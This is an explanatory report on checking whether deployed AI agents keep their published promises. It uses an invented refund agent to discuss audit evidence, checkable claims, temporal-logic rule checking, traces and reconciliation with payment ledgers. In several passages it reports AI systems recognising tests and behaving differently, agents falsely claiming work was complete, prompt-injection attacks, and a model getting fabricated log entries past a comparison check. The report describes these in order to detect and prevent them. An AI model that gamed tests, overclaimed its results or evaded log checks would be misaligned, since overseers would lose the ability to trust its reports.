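# Verifying that AI deployment principles hold in practice

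## Why a design document does not show how a system behaves

Verifying an AI deployment principle means finding out whether an AI system in daily use does what the organisation running it promised. A *principle* is a general promise of the kind that companies and public bodies publish under headings such as transparency (people will know when they are dealing with AI), reliability (the system will do its job correctly and consistently) and human oversight (a person can correct the system or stop it). To check a principle, someone first has to restate it as a *claim*, a statement precise enough for evidence to show it false. A *breach* is a case in which the system or its operators do not do what the claim states.

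Checking matters most for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over several steps by using tools such as databases, payment systems or a browser. If a chatbot gets a shop's refund policy wrong, it misinforms a customer, but an agent making the same mistake may already have sent the money. Usually one organisation, the *provider*, builds the model or system, and another, the *deployer*, puts it to use. A laboratory that runs its own agents on its own work is both provider and deployer.

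An invented retailer has a refund agent that runs on an outside provider's model and handles 10,000 requests a month. About 600 of these requests are for more than 200 euros, and a member of staff must approve those refunds before the agent pays them. The retailer promises that it tells customers they are dealing with AI, that the agent follows the refund policy, and that staff can overrule or stop the agent. Its design document has a diagram with the approval step between the agent and the payment system, but the diagram shows only that somebody intended the step to be there.

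### Design and operation

Financial auditors faced this problem long before AI agents existed, and their vocabulary applies well here. They examine *controls*, which are measures meant to make a claim true, such as an approval step or a spending limit. The PCAOB, the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, distinguishes two properties of a control in *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing companies' financial controls. A control has *design effectiveness* if it would prevent or detect the errors that matter when competent people with the necessary authority operate it as prescribed. It has *operating effectiveness* if it is in fact operating as designed and the person performing it has that authority and competence.

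Design and operation call for different evidence. For design, an auditor can usually rely on a walkthrough, which means following one transaction from its origin to the company's books while questioning staff and inspecting documents. For operation, the PCAOB lists four kinds of test, from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them work, inspecting records, and performing the control again independently. Asking alone is not enough to conclude that a control works. Tests over a longer period give more evidence than tests over a shorter one. It generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it is working, and checkers of AI systems would do well to adopt the same principle.

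For the invented retailer, asking the head of customer service about large refunds ranks lowest on that scale. Inspection means matching each of a month's 600 large refunds to an approval time-stamped before the refund. Re-performance means having a second person decide a sample of the same cases from scratch, then comparing the decisions.

The same split appears in the reports that technology companies give business customers. In a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls as of one date and, as the audit firm Schellman notes, does not test how they operated over time. A Type 2 report covers both design and operation. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and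 SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists its components. Management asserts in writing that the controls were suitably designed and operated effectively throughout a specified period, and the accountant gives an opinion on that assertion and describes the tests and their results. Companies new to the process often begin with a Type 1 report, according to KPMG's *SOC2* (2025). Knowing only that a company has a SOC 2 report therefore leaves open the more important question of whether its controls worked over time.

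If the provider of the invented retailer's model supplies a clean Type 2 report, that report is evidence about the provider's controls, but not about the 200-euro approval step, which the retailer's own staff perform. KPMG states plainly that a company that outsources a task stays accountable for it. A Type 2 report also doesn't guarantee that the auditor's work was sound. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes a May 2026 alert from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which warned the people who review accounting firms' work about SOC 2 engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures regardless of the client.

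Under AS 2201, an auditor can call a control effective even if it sometimes fails, because no set of controls gives absolute assurance. The promise "A person approves every refund above 200 euros" allows no exceptions. If staff approved 597 of 600 such refunds before payment, an auditor might well call the approval step effective, but the retailer would still have broken its promise three times.

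AS 2201 also assumes that an automated control will keep working the same way unless someone changes it or something around it. Auditors therefore generally treat automated controls as lower risk than controls that depend on a person, provided that the company's general IT controls are sound. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary software, but not always for AI agents. It holds if the 200-euro limit is code in the payment system that blocks any larger payment without an approval, but not if the limit is a sentence in the agent's prompt (the standing written instructions that the model receives before each task). A design document may not show which arrangement the company uses, because it can describe both in the same words.

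### How a sound design fails in use

Even when nobody changes a system, its behaviour can differ from what its design document describes. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that AI outputs are typically non-deterministic, so the same input can produce subtly or even vastly different behaviour. One successful demonstration therefore doesn't show that the system will behave the same way next time. Suppose that the invented agent misapplies the refund policy at random, on average once in 500 requests. A pre-launch test of 50 requests would have about a 90% chance of showing no errors (0.998^50 ≈ 0.90), yet the agent would make about 20 such errors a month in live use.

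After deployment, the provider may replace the model with a newer version, or the deployer may edit the prompt or connect another tool. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) stresses that a deployed system usually has several models inside a longer pipeline, and failures can come from the way the parts fit together. A small edit may therefore have effects that the editor wasn't looking for. After a week of late deliveries, a manager at the invented retailer might add a line to the prompt asking the agent to be generous with unhappy customers, and the agent might begin to waive return deadlines. The diagram in the design document would still be accurate. Under a related rule, auditors can rely on a replacement control only once it has been in effect long enough for them to test it. By the same reasoning, last quarter's results apply only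 to the model and prompt that were in use then.

Designers have less control over users than over any other part of the arrangement. Users adapt to what a system does and find uses for it that nobody planned. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, as an example of unplanned use. Customers of the invented retailer might discover that two requests for 190 euros go straight through, while one request for 380 euros waits for a person. Every control would be working as the document describes, but customers would have exposed a flaw that was in the design from the beginning. Records of live use can therefore give reviewers reason to reverse a verdict on the system's design as well as on its operation.

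Controls can also fail without any involvement from AI, because people switch them off or skip them. Auditors call one version of this management override, and AS 2201 requires them to consider whether a company has controls against it. The PCAOB adds that these controls may be particularly important at smaller companies, where senior managers perform more of the controls themselves. At the invented retailer, a supervisor facing a queue of large refunds after a holiday sale raises the approval threshold to 500 euros for the weekend and forgets to lower it again. Rushing makes such lapses more likely. Zain Shabbir, who leads controls examinations at KPMG, describes companies that rush services to market and then struggle to put in place controls that match their commitments to customers. KPMG sells these examinations, so his view should be treated with some caution. Vadlamani and colleagues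 see the same pressure among AI laboratories, where competition rewards early release over careful evaluation.

These failures can happen in deployed agents, but it is much less clear how often they do. Vadlamani and colleagues argue for continuous auditing in a position paper and do not count failures. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops to sort monitoring after release into six categories, and they judge best practices, validated methods and even common terminology to be "nascent". A deployer cannot look up a typical failure rate, so it has to measure how often its own agent fails.

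### Models that recognise a test

More testing before launch would catch some of these failures, but AI models pose a problem that ordinary software does not. A model may detect signs that it is being tested, and may behave differently as a result, which is known as *evaluation awareness*. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and reduced the exhaust fumes while the tests lasted. Engineers programmed the cars to do this deliberately, but training could produce similar behavior in a model without anyone intending it.

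Rao and colleagues report that researchers have found models detecting evaluations "in some instances", which raises the suspicion that those models act differently once deployed. Evaluators voice the same concern in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The article's strongest statement is from Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in contexts where models believe that nobody is watching or controlling them. Neither statement includes a rate. Selsam's is an insider's judgement and worth taking seriously, but it is hard to use to correct test results.

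Two quantities would be needed for such a correction, and they are easy to run together. One is the share of test cases that the model recognises, *r*. The other is the change in behaviour when it does. Write *b* for the breach rate in ordinary work and *b′* for the breach rate in recognised tests. If the model treats the unrecognised tests like ordinary work, the test as a whole will show a breach rate of

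*r* × *b′* + (1 − *r*) × *b*.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model recognises half the tests it is given and never breaches the policy in those tests, but breaches it in 2% of all other cases. The measured breach rate is then 1%, half the true rate. Running ten times as many tests would not correct this, because the estimate would still converge on 1%. But if the model breaches the policy equally often whether or not it recognises a test, recognition does not bias the measured rate. Evidence that a model recognised a test therefore does not by itself show that the result was misleading.

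Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the test's specific settings. He also sees fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks to pursue a long-term goal beyond the task. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another research nonprofit, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best available evidence about model safety. Both views seem right, and they suggest that pre-launch tests can support a judgement about a system's design. Evidence about its operation has to come mainly from live work or from test cases very close to it, because a system can easily recognise an artificial case such as a request from "Test Customer" about order 00001.

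### What EU law requires, and when

For deployers in the European Union, some of these promises are also legal duties. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places obligations on providers and deployers, whom Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as developers and users. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed only part of the Act, though people have often described the whole Act as delayed since then. The dates below follow *Article 113* of the amended Act and the Act's transitional rules for systems and models already on the market.

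| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Measures to support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI; disclosing deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for systems already on the market) |
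| Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties, standalone systems (hiring, education, credit scoring) | 2 December 2027, moved from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties, AI inside regulated products (medical devices, toys, lifts) | 2 August 2028, moved from 2 August 2027 |

According to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the later deadline for marking covers generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) instead gives the cut-off as 2 December 2026, which would extend the later deadline to systems released in the four months between those dates.

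The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI applies whether or not a system is high-risk, except where the fact is obvious from the context. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act places this duty on the provider. According to Data Protection Report, a company that develops a chatbot under its own brand carries the provider's duty, even if another firm built the underlying model. If the invented refund agent speaks to customers under the retailer's name, the retailer has to make sure they are told that it is AI.

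The retailer's other two promises are that its agent follows the refund policy and that its staff can stop the agent. The Act's requirements on accuracy and human oversight apply to high-risk systems, and refund handling does not resemble the high-risk uses that the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives as examples, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit. The invented agent is probably not high-risk, though a lawyer would have to confirm it. If so, the Act will not, on any date in the table, require the retailer to show that it keeps either promise. Customers then have the retailer's word for both, plus whatever protection contract and consumer law give them.

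## Turning a principle into claims that can be checked

The invented retailer promises that staff can overrule or stop its refund agent. The promise is worded so that almost nothing could show it to be false. Even one reversal by a manager in a year would count as overruling the agent, and a checker who finds that nobody reversed a decision in March still can't tell whether staff could have.

A practical way to turn the promise into claims is to take each verb and write down who must do what, in which cases and by when. "Overrule" gives at least two claims: staff approve large refunds before the agent pays them, and staff can reverse any other decision when a customer complains. "Stop" gives another, perhaps that any shift supervisor can halt the agent within five minutes. The design document includes only the approval step, so the retailer has not yet built everything it promised.

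Each claim then needs seven entries: the cases it covers, the measure, the threshold between pass and fail, the period, the evidence, the *accountable owner* (the named person who answers for the claim and has the authority to change or stop the system) and the consequence of failure. Much of the evidence will come from *traces*. A trace is the ordered record of what an agent read, decided and did in one task. For three of the invented retailer's claims, the entries might look like this:

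| | Refund policy | AI notice | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | At most 2% of refund decisions in a month break the written policy | Every customer gets a notice that they are dealing with AI before the agent's first message | A member of staff approves every refund above 200 euros before the agent pays it |
| **Cases** | All decisions, including refusals and part-payments (about 10,000 a month) | All conversations, in every channel and language | All refunds above 200 euros, treating several refunds on one order as a single refund (about 600 a month, plus split refunds) |
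| **Measure** | Decisions that break the policy, divided by all decisions | Number of conversations without the notice | Number of refunds without an earlier approval |
| **Threshold** | 2% | Zero | Zero |
| **Period** | Calendar month | Calendar month, plus a check after every software release | Calendar month |
| **Evidence** | A random sample of traces; a second person decides each case again under the policy text in force that day | The log of what appeared on the customer's screen; a test conversation in each channel | Time stamps in the payment and approval records, for every case |
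| **Owner** | Head of customer service | Head of the online shop | Finance director |
| **If it fails** | Staff take over the kinds of request with the most errors; the retailer pays customers whom the agent wrongly refused | The retailer takes the agent off that channel until the notice works | The payment system blocks the agent's large refunds until the owner has found the cause |

The row for cases needs the most care. Treating several refunds on one order as a single refund stops customers from splitting a request to avoid approval. Without the words "in every channel", the retailer could meet the notice claim on its website without telling customers who email that a machine is answering.

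The thresholds differ because one promise is stricter than the other. The approval claim allows no exceptions, and software can compare all 600 cases. The policy claim allows about 200 wrong decisions a month, and a person has to judge each case, so the retailer will check a sample large enough to tell a 2% error rate from 3%. The retailer chose the 2% limit and should be able to explain it. One defensible basis is the error rate of the staff who handled refunds before the agent did.

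Deployers seem to skip this step often enough for practitioners to complain about it. At workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST, participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and they wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. They were also unsure what was supposed to happen after someone detected an anomaly. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Deployers can agree on an answer much more easily before a problem arises than while they are dealing with one.

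### Why the measure has to come first

Vadlamani and colleagues recount a long dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant in the US criminal justice system is to reoffend. The dispute arose because nobody had settled what "fair" meant. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in *false positive rates*, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool had rated as likely to reoffend, and argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants. The developer, Northpointe, answered that the tool was *calibrated* across groups, meaning that a given score went with the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. The auditing program AVOIR later confirmed each side's claim under that side's definition of fairness.

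A made-up example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a tool sorts people into high and low risk, and in every group 60% of the high-risk people and 20% of the low-risk people go on to reoffend, so the tool is calibrated. In a group of 1,000 people of whom 400 reoffend, it must rate 500 as high risk, 200 of whom will not reoffend. In another group of 1,000, of whom 300 reoffend, it must rate 250 as high risk, 100 of whom will not reoffend. The false positive rate is 200 out of 600 (33%) in the first group and 100 out of 700 (14%) in the second. With these rates of reoffending, the tool could equalise the false positive rates only if "high risk" or "low risk" meant something different in each group, so more data would not have settled the argument.

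The invented retailer could end up in the same position. Suppose that in one month the agent refuses 1,000 of its 10,000 requests and breaks the policy 200 times, and that 150 of those errors are wrongful refusals. The retailer's auditor divides 200 by 10,000 and reports an error rate of 2%, which is a pass. A consumer group looks only at refusals and reports that 15% of them were wrong. Both figures are correct. If the retailer cares about wrongful refusals, it needs a separate claim about them, and it has to write that claim before the month begins, because each side can pick the denominator that suits it once the results are in.

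### Looking for claims that are missing

Precise claims can still leave out something important. Each of the six monitoring categories from Rao and colleagues comes with a question, and a deployer can use the questions to look for gaps:

| Category | NIST's question | The invented refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | The policy claim covers decisions |
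| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Missing: how long customers wait when the model or the payment system is down |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | The AI notice covers part; missing: whether the agent describes the refund policy correctly |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Missing: whether a customer can talk the agent into a refund by hiding instructions in a message |
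| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | The AI notice covers one duty; missing: data protection |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Missing: whether the agent refuses some groups of customers more often than others |

The gap under human factors is easy to overlook. If the agent tells a customer that the return deadline has passed when it hasn't, the customer may never file a request, and there will be no refund decision to count when checking the policy claim. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for false statements by its chatbot. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) cites the case as a cautionary tale for companies adopting the technology.

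How much to trust the six categories depends on how they were developed. NIST staff first drafted a set of categories from 23 papers. They also gave the papers' abstracts to three language models, with a prompt suggesting that "approximately 6 categories should be sufficient", and used the answers to revise the draft. Three online workshops followed in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. (These add up to 216, but Rao and colleagues give a total of over 250.) Participants in the largest workshop proposed their own categories before seeing and criticising NIST's draft. Meanwhile, staff expanded the reading list to 87 papers by following citations and taking suggestions from participants. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into the categories.

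The six categories summarise what practitioners and researchers were discussing in 2025. There could have been more or fewer of them, and they overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. Operational and compliance monitoring made up a smaller share of the material than the others, so the list is probably least complete there. The list is a good prompt for a drafting meeting, but a set of claims can cover every category and still be incomplete.

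### Breaking a broad claim into parts

Some claims are too broad for a single measurement. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) arrange such a claim as a tree, with the claim at the top. The next level lists objectives, each tied to one component of the system and one stage of its life. The level below that lists the risks that could prevent each objective from being met, and the bottom level lists tests, each tied to a source of evidence that reports success or failure. A test's score is its share of successes. Each score higher in the tree is a weighted average of the scores below it, and the method compares the score at every level with a threshold.

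In the worked example, a fictitious firm of 2,000 staff is trying out Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, and a custom agent called PolicyHelper. The scores are also fictitious, so they illustrate the method and are not findings about Copilot. The firm's board claims that the two systems protect data and resist attack.

The data branch carries 60% of the weight and has four tests: the labelling of sensitive files (0.78), rules that stop Copilot from summarising them (0.85), logging (0.95) and controls on outside AI tools (0.90). Their weighted average is 0.85, above the threshold of 0.80. The other branch concerns how users interact with the system. Its tests are simulated attacks (0.70, because 3 of 10 attempts to slip in hostile instructions succeeded), protection during use (0.80) and access control (0.90). That branch averages 0.77 and fails. The overall score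 is

0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.77 = 0.818,

which is above the board's 80%, so the claim passes as "Green with Exceptions".

The breakdown is much more useful than the total because it shows which part failed and the evidence for it. The simulated attacks make up half of a branch that counts for 40% of the total, so the firm would have stayed green until almost 4 in 10 attacks succeeded. Lupo and colleagues recognise that weighted scores can dilute local failures. They respond that the method checks each branch separately and records every failure as an exception to put right, which helps if the people in charge look beyond the green rating. They compare the total to a supermarket bill, which reduces many items to one sum. But prices on a bill are all in the same currency, and it is hard to say how many labelled files make up for a successful attack.

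For the invented retailer, averaging could be misleading. If staff approved 597 of 600 large refunds, every customer got the AI notice and 98% of decisions followed the policy, the plain average would be about 99%, despite the three unapproved refunds. Each claim should therefore pass or fail on its own. Within a claim, the tree can still help find the cause of a failure. The policy claim might divide into finding the right order, applying the right deadline and calculating the right amount, with a separate error count for each. The tree's scores also depend on accurate evidence. Lupo and colleagues leave the soundness of the underlying tools to others, so a faulty log would still produce a good score.

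### Rules about the order of events

The approval claim is mostly about order, since the approval has to come before the payment. Alamdari and colleagues write claims of this kind in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a notation long used to check software and hardware. LTL adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not", and the relevant ones here are *always* (□), *eventually* (◇) and *until* (U). One of their examples for a finance application is close to the retailer's rule: the system must not process a transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation.

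For a single refund above 200 euros, the invented retailer's rule would be

□¬pay ∨ (¬pay U approve).

Under this rule, the agent pays only if a member of staff has already approved. To check the rule, a *labeller* marks each entry in the trace with the facts that hold there, such as "pay" or "approve". A checker then rewrites the rule after each entry, keeping only what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy.

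Suppose the trace of a 380-euro refund has three entries: the agent looks up the order, the agent pays, and a supervisor approves. The first entry leaves the rule unchanged. At the second, "pay" is true before "approve" has been true, so the rule becomes false and the checker reports a violation and the entry that caused it. The supervisor's approval comes too late to change that. If the supervisor had approved before the payment, the rule would have become true at the approval. Alamdari and colleagues prove that if the labels are perfect, nothing later in the trace can overturn a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied".

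A check can also return a third verdict, "not violated or satisfied yet". A common drafting mistake is to omit a deadline, so that the claim can never be found violated. For example, no log could disprove the claim that every customer who asks for a person eventually reaches one, because a customer who is still waiting may reach someone tomorrow. If the claim instead required this within, say, one working day, a log could show a violation.

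Alamdari and colleagues compared two ways of finding breaches in an agent's log. In one, a language model reads the log and lists the breaches. In the other, a language model labels the facts at each step and a rule checker applies the logic to those labels. They tested both on logs from agents in three simulated settings (planning truck deliveries, cooking in a text game and taking measurements in a science game) and scored each method on a scale that penalises both missed breaches and false alarms. The rule checker did best throughout, and even with small models as labellers it beat the largest models judging alone. Giving the judges a correct list of facts for every step did not reliably help them, which suggests that they had difficulty reasoning about the order of events. In a separate test on artificial traces, smaller models began to fail on a simple two-event rule when the events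 were about 10 steps apart. The strongest models coped with gaps of up to 1,000 steps on that rule, but their accuracy also fell on a more complicated one.

The comparison somewhat favours the rule checker. The correct answers came from the same checker running on perfect labels, so the experiment could not test whether the formulas captured what their writers meant. The judges included models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, so the gap may have narrowed. These limits matter little for the approval claim, because payments and approvals are already separate entries in the retailer's records and ordinary code can compare their time stamps.

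Labelling accuracy matters more when the facts need interpretation. It was 98% or 99% in the science game but only 77% to 79% in the delivery task. If the retailer wanted a rule requiring the agent to explain every refusal before closing a case, the labeller would have to decide what counts as an explanation, and its mistakes would carry over into the verdict.

### When the measure replaces the principle

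A serious objection to checkable claims is that an organisation will work to satisfy them and forget the principle. Participants in NIST's workshops raised two versions of this objection. One was Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a means of control. The other was the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get. At the invented retailer, supervisors could approve each of the 600 large refunds in two seconds without reading it. The approval claim would still pass, although supervisors would no longer be overseeing the refunds. Or a manager could cut the rate of policy breaches by rewriting the policy to permit whatever the agent already does. Alamdari and colleagues concede a similar danger in their own method, since a formal rule may miss much of the social idea it represents.

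The best reply is that a vague principle protects people even less. In the COMPAS dispute, each side could choose a meaning of "fair" that supported its case. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that much work on AI safety still assumes that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it", and a deployer that applies this standard to itself gets to judge its own conduct. A written claim gives critics something specific to challenge. Someone who notices the two-second approvals can show how the retailer meets the claim while defeating its purpose, and the retailer can then add a claim about how many wrong refunds its reviewers catch.

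That reply holds only if the retailer keeps the original promise on file above the claims and regularly asks how the agent could meet every claim and still break the promise. The people who handle complaints can probably answer this better than the claims' owners, who look good when their claims pass. Even then, no list will cover everything customers understand by being treated fairly. If the retailer announces that its agent passed, it should also publish the claims so that customers can see what was and wasn't checked.

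## Keeping records that can serve as evidence

Nearly every claim in the invented retailer's table depends on records that the retailer's own systems write. An outside checker didn't see the agent pay a refund, and has to work out from those records whether anyone approved it. Before reading any traces, the checker needs a list of the agents in use. An agent missing from that list has no claims to meet and no accountable owner, and probably nobody keeps its traces.

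### Finding every agent

Many organisations would struggle to produce such a list. Rao and colleagues describe the difficulty as "Not knowing who's using what systems where". Staff may use personal accounts and devices even when their employer provides approved AI tools, and identifiers for agents are not yet standardised.

An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named owner, an approval record and a list of the accounts and keys it uses. If several agents share an account, or an agent uses an employee's login, it is hard to tell who did what. The inventory should also list each agent's model, the tools it can call and where its traces are kept.

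Asking department heads which agents they run is a weaker check on the inventory than comparing it with records kept for other reasons, such as invoices from model providers or the payment system's list of accounts. Suppose the invented retailer's inventory lists one agent that can pay customers, but the payment system has two automated accounts with that power. The second belongs to an agent that the marketing team built to send goodwill credits, and none of the retailer's claims cover it. This comparison would still miss an employee who pastes complaints into a personal chatbot account, so the retailer can never be certain that the inventory is complete.

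### What a trace must hold

A good trace lets a stranger reconstruct an action and see why the system allowed it. This is the record of one invented refund:

| Field | Invented record | What it lets a checker do |
|---|---|---|
| **Refund number and time** | R-20418, 12 March, 10:02:14 | Find the same refund in other systems |
| **Agent identity** | refund-agent, using its own payment account | Rule out that a person or another agent made the payment |
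| **Versions** | Model version 4.2, prompt version 31, refund policy version 7 | Apply the rules in force that day |
| **Permissions in force** | Read orders; pay up to 200 euros alone, more with an approval | See what the agent could do at that moment |
| **Inputs read** | Customer's message; order 88213, delivered 2 March, 380 euros | Decide the case again from the same facts |
| **Tool call** | Pay 380 euros to the original card for order 88213 | Know exactly what the agent asked for |
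| **Authorisation decision** | Payment system allowed the call under its large-refund rule | Confirm that software outside the model applied the limit |
| **Human approval** | A-5531: supervisor approved 380 euros for order 88213 at 10:01:50 | Confirm who approved what, and that it came first |
| **Result** | Payment P-77120 accepted at 10:02:15 | Confirm that the money moved |

A checker could use the version numbers to find the edit described earlier, in which a manager asks the agent to be generous with unhappy customers. Comparing decisions under prompt versions 30 and 31 would show when the agent began to waive deadlines.

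The amount and order number matter just as much. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out a gap in a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft's minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but omit the values that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A refund log that met only this minimum could show that the supervisor approved a refund, but not whether it was for 38 euros or 380.

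Approvals should also come from a system that the agent cannot write to. In a teaching case that Zhao constructed, a firm requires a person to use an authorisation server to approve each external email that has an attachment. The agent sends a document to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in the agent's own chat window, but the server has no approval for that recipient and document. Zhao counts the email as a breach. The click shows only that the chat interface logged a confirmation under the user's account. The same requirement applies to approval A-5531 in the invented refund record.

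Software should write each entry when the event happens, a point that *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) draws from compliance guidance. The retailer's claim is about the order of approval and payment, which a summary written after the payment could easily get wrong. *Auditable Agents* (2026) treats a check as undecidable if the record lacks a field that the policy requires. If A-5531 had no time stamp, a checker would know that someone approved the refund but not whether they did so before the payment.

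*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes developers responsible for building logs that capture inputs, tool calls and outcomes, and deployers responsible for configuring and protecting them. Before signing a contract, a deployer should therefore find out which log fields it can get. The Consensus also recommends that developers log the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. This can help explain a mistake, but it is the model's own account and may be inaccurate.

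### Why the agent's own account is not enough

When a refund agent finishes a case, it might write "Refund completed, policy checked". *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) separates an agent's records into a plan, a report and a log of tool calls. The agent writes the plan and the report as text, while the log lists the calls it executed, and the text can differ from the log.

*AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents that build or edit other agents. In the editing task, the evaluators compared what each edited agent claimed to have done with logs of its effects, its final state and its output. They found at least one contradiction in 13 of 33 runs, though the share of individual claims that were false was probably lower. The evaluators also examined the final reports of the agents doing the building. The record did not support nine of these reports, and in all nine the agent claimed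 that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. One agent said its work was validated and every citation resolved, just after a judge had told it that no citations matched.

These were small tests on software tasks, so they do not give an error rate for refunds. But AI developers report the same problem in their own models. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic now scores its models for false completion claims, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it sees in coding work.

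Often the agent did something but reported a broader result. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that a report cite the record that supports each claim and say what remains unverified. For a refund, "I sent payment request R-20418; the bank has not yet confirmed it" would be much easier to check than "Refund completed".

The log of tool calls is better evidence, but its independence is limited too. A program called a *harness* runs the agent, passes messages between the model and its tools, and usually writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. One widely used coding harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness refused the reply and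 recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. This and similar refusals left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model. Misleading records were much rarer overall, making up 33 of the 365 unaltered records checked, and nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent.

Careful reading does not reliably reveal that a record has been altered, and readers who have only the record cannot see what someone left out of it. Dai and colleagues made a hard-to-spot change to one item in each of 115 records, then asked AI models and people which records looked altered. One model caught 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. Another caught 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Human readers, judging by majority vote in groups of three, caught 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

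### Comparing traces with the payment ledger

A record from a system that the agent cannot write to gives a checker much better evidence. For refunds, this is the payment ledger. The agent can request a payment, but it can't stop the payment system from recording it and can't edit the entry afterwards. *Reconciliation* means matching each trace to a ledger entry by refund number, amount and recipient, then each ledger entry to a trace.

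Suppose that in March the invented retailer has traces for 8,950 payments, while the ledger has 8,953 refunds from the agent's account:

| Where the refund appears | Number | What staff find |
|---|---|---|
| Traces and ledger | 8,948 | The details match |
| Traces only | 2 | The bank rejected both payments, but the agent told the customers they had been paid |
| Ledger only | 5 | A supervisor used the agent's account for three payments; the logging software was down for the other two |

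Comparing only the totals would have shown a difference of three and hidden the other discrepancies. The supervisor's payments also show why the agent needs its own account. In Zhao's teaching case, a mail gateway records four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log lists three. People also use that account, so the auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth.

A refused request never produces a payment, so the checker can't use the payment ledger to find refusals missing from the traces. Because the retailer's policy claim covers refusals too, the checker also needs a count of requests from the web form and mail server. If 10,000 requests arrived and the retailer has 9,940 traces, 60 customers may have received no answer, or a decision that nobody has checked.

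Zhao proves that an agent's log alone cannot establish a claim about every action if the agent or its operators could have left something out. Suppose that in one month the agent pays two large refunds, both with approval. In another month it pays the same two and a third without approval, but leaves the third out of the log. The logs are identical, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict for both months. If the rule finds that every large refund was approved, it will be wrong about the second month.

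As with financial controls, it takes less evidence to show a failure than to show compliance. One ledger entry for a large refund by the agent is enough if the approval record is complete and contains no matching approval. The record has to be complete because otherwise the retailer might just have lost the approval. If the approval system lost an hour of data, Zhao would call an affected refund undecidable and report the lost data as a separate record-keeping failure. The retailer should publish a result such as "599 approved, 1 undecidable" and not count the undecidable case as a pass.

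Dai and colleagues measured how well two-way comparison works for coding agents. They placed one recorder between the harness and the model, where it copied every request and reply, and another where the agent ran programs and changed files. In the most demanding test of unseen records, they fixed the matching rules before the runs began. The comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. In 15 of those clean records, it found tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped.

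In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but under the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. The researchers reduced these false alarms to one by adding exceptions after seeing the records. In a further test, an AI model that knew the matching rules got fabricated entries past the check by copying genuine sentences from elsewhere in the record. All 35 attempts worked until the researchers allowed each genuine item to match only once. These tests used coding tasks lasting at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not apply to refunds. A payment ledger is also easier to match, because amounts and refund numbers need no interpretation.

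### What a hash chain can reveal

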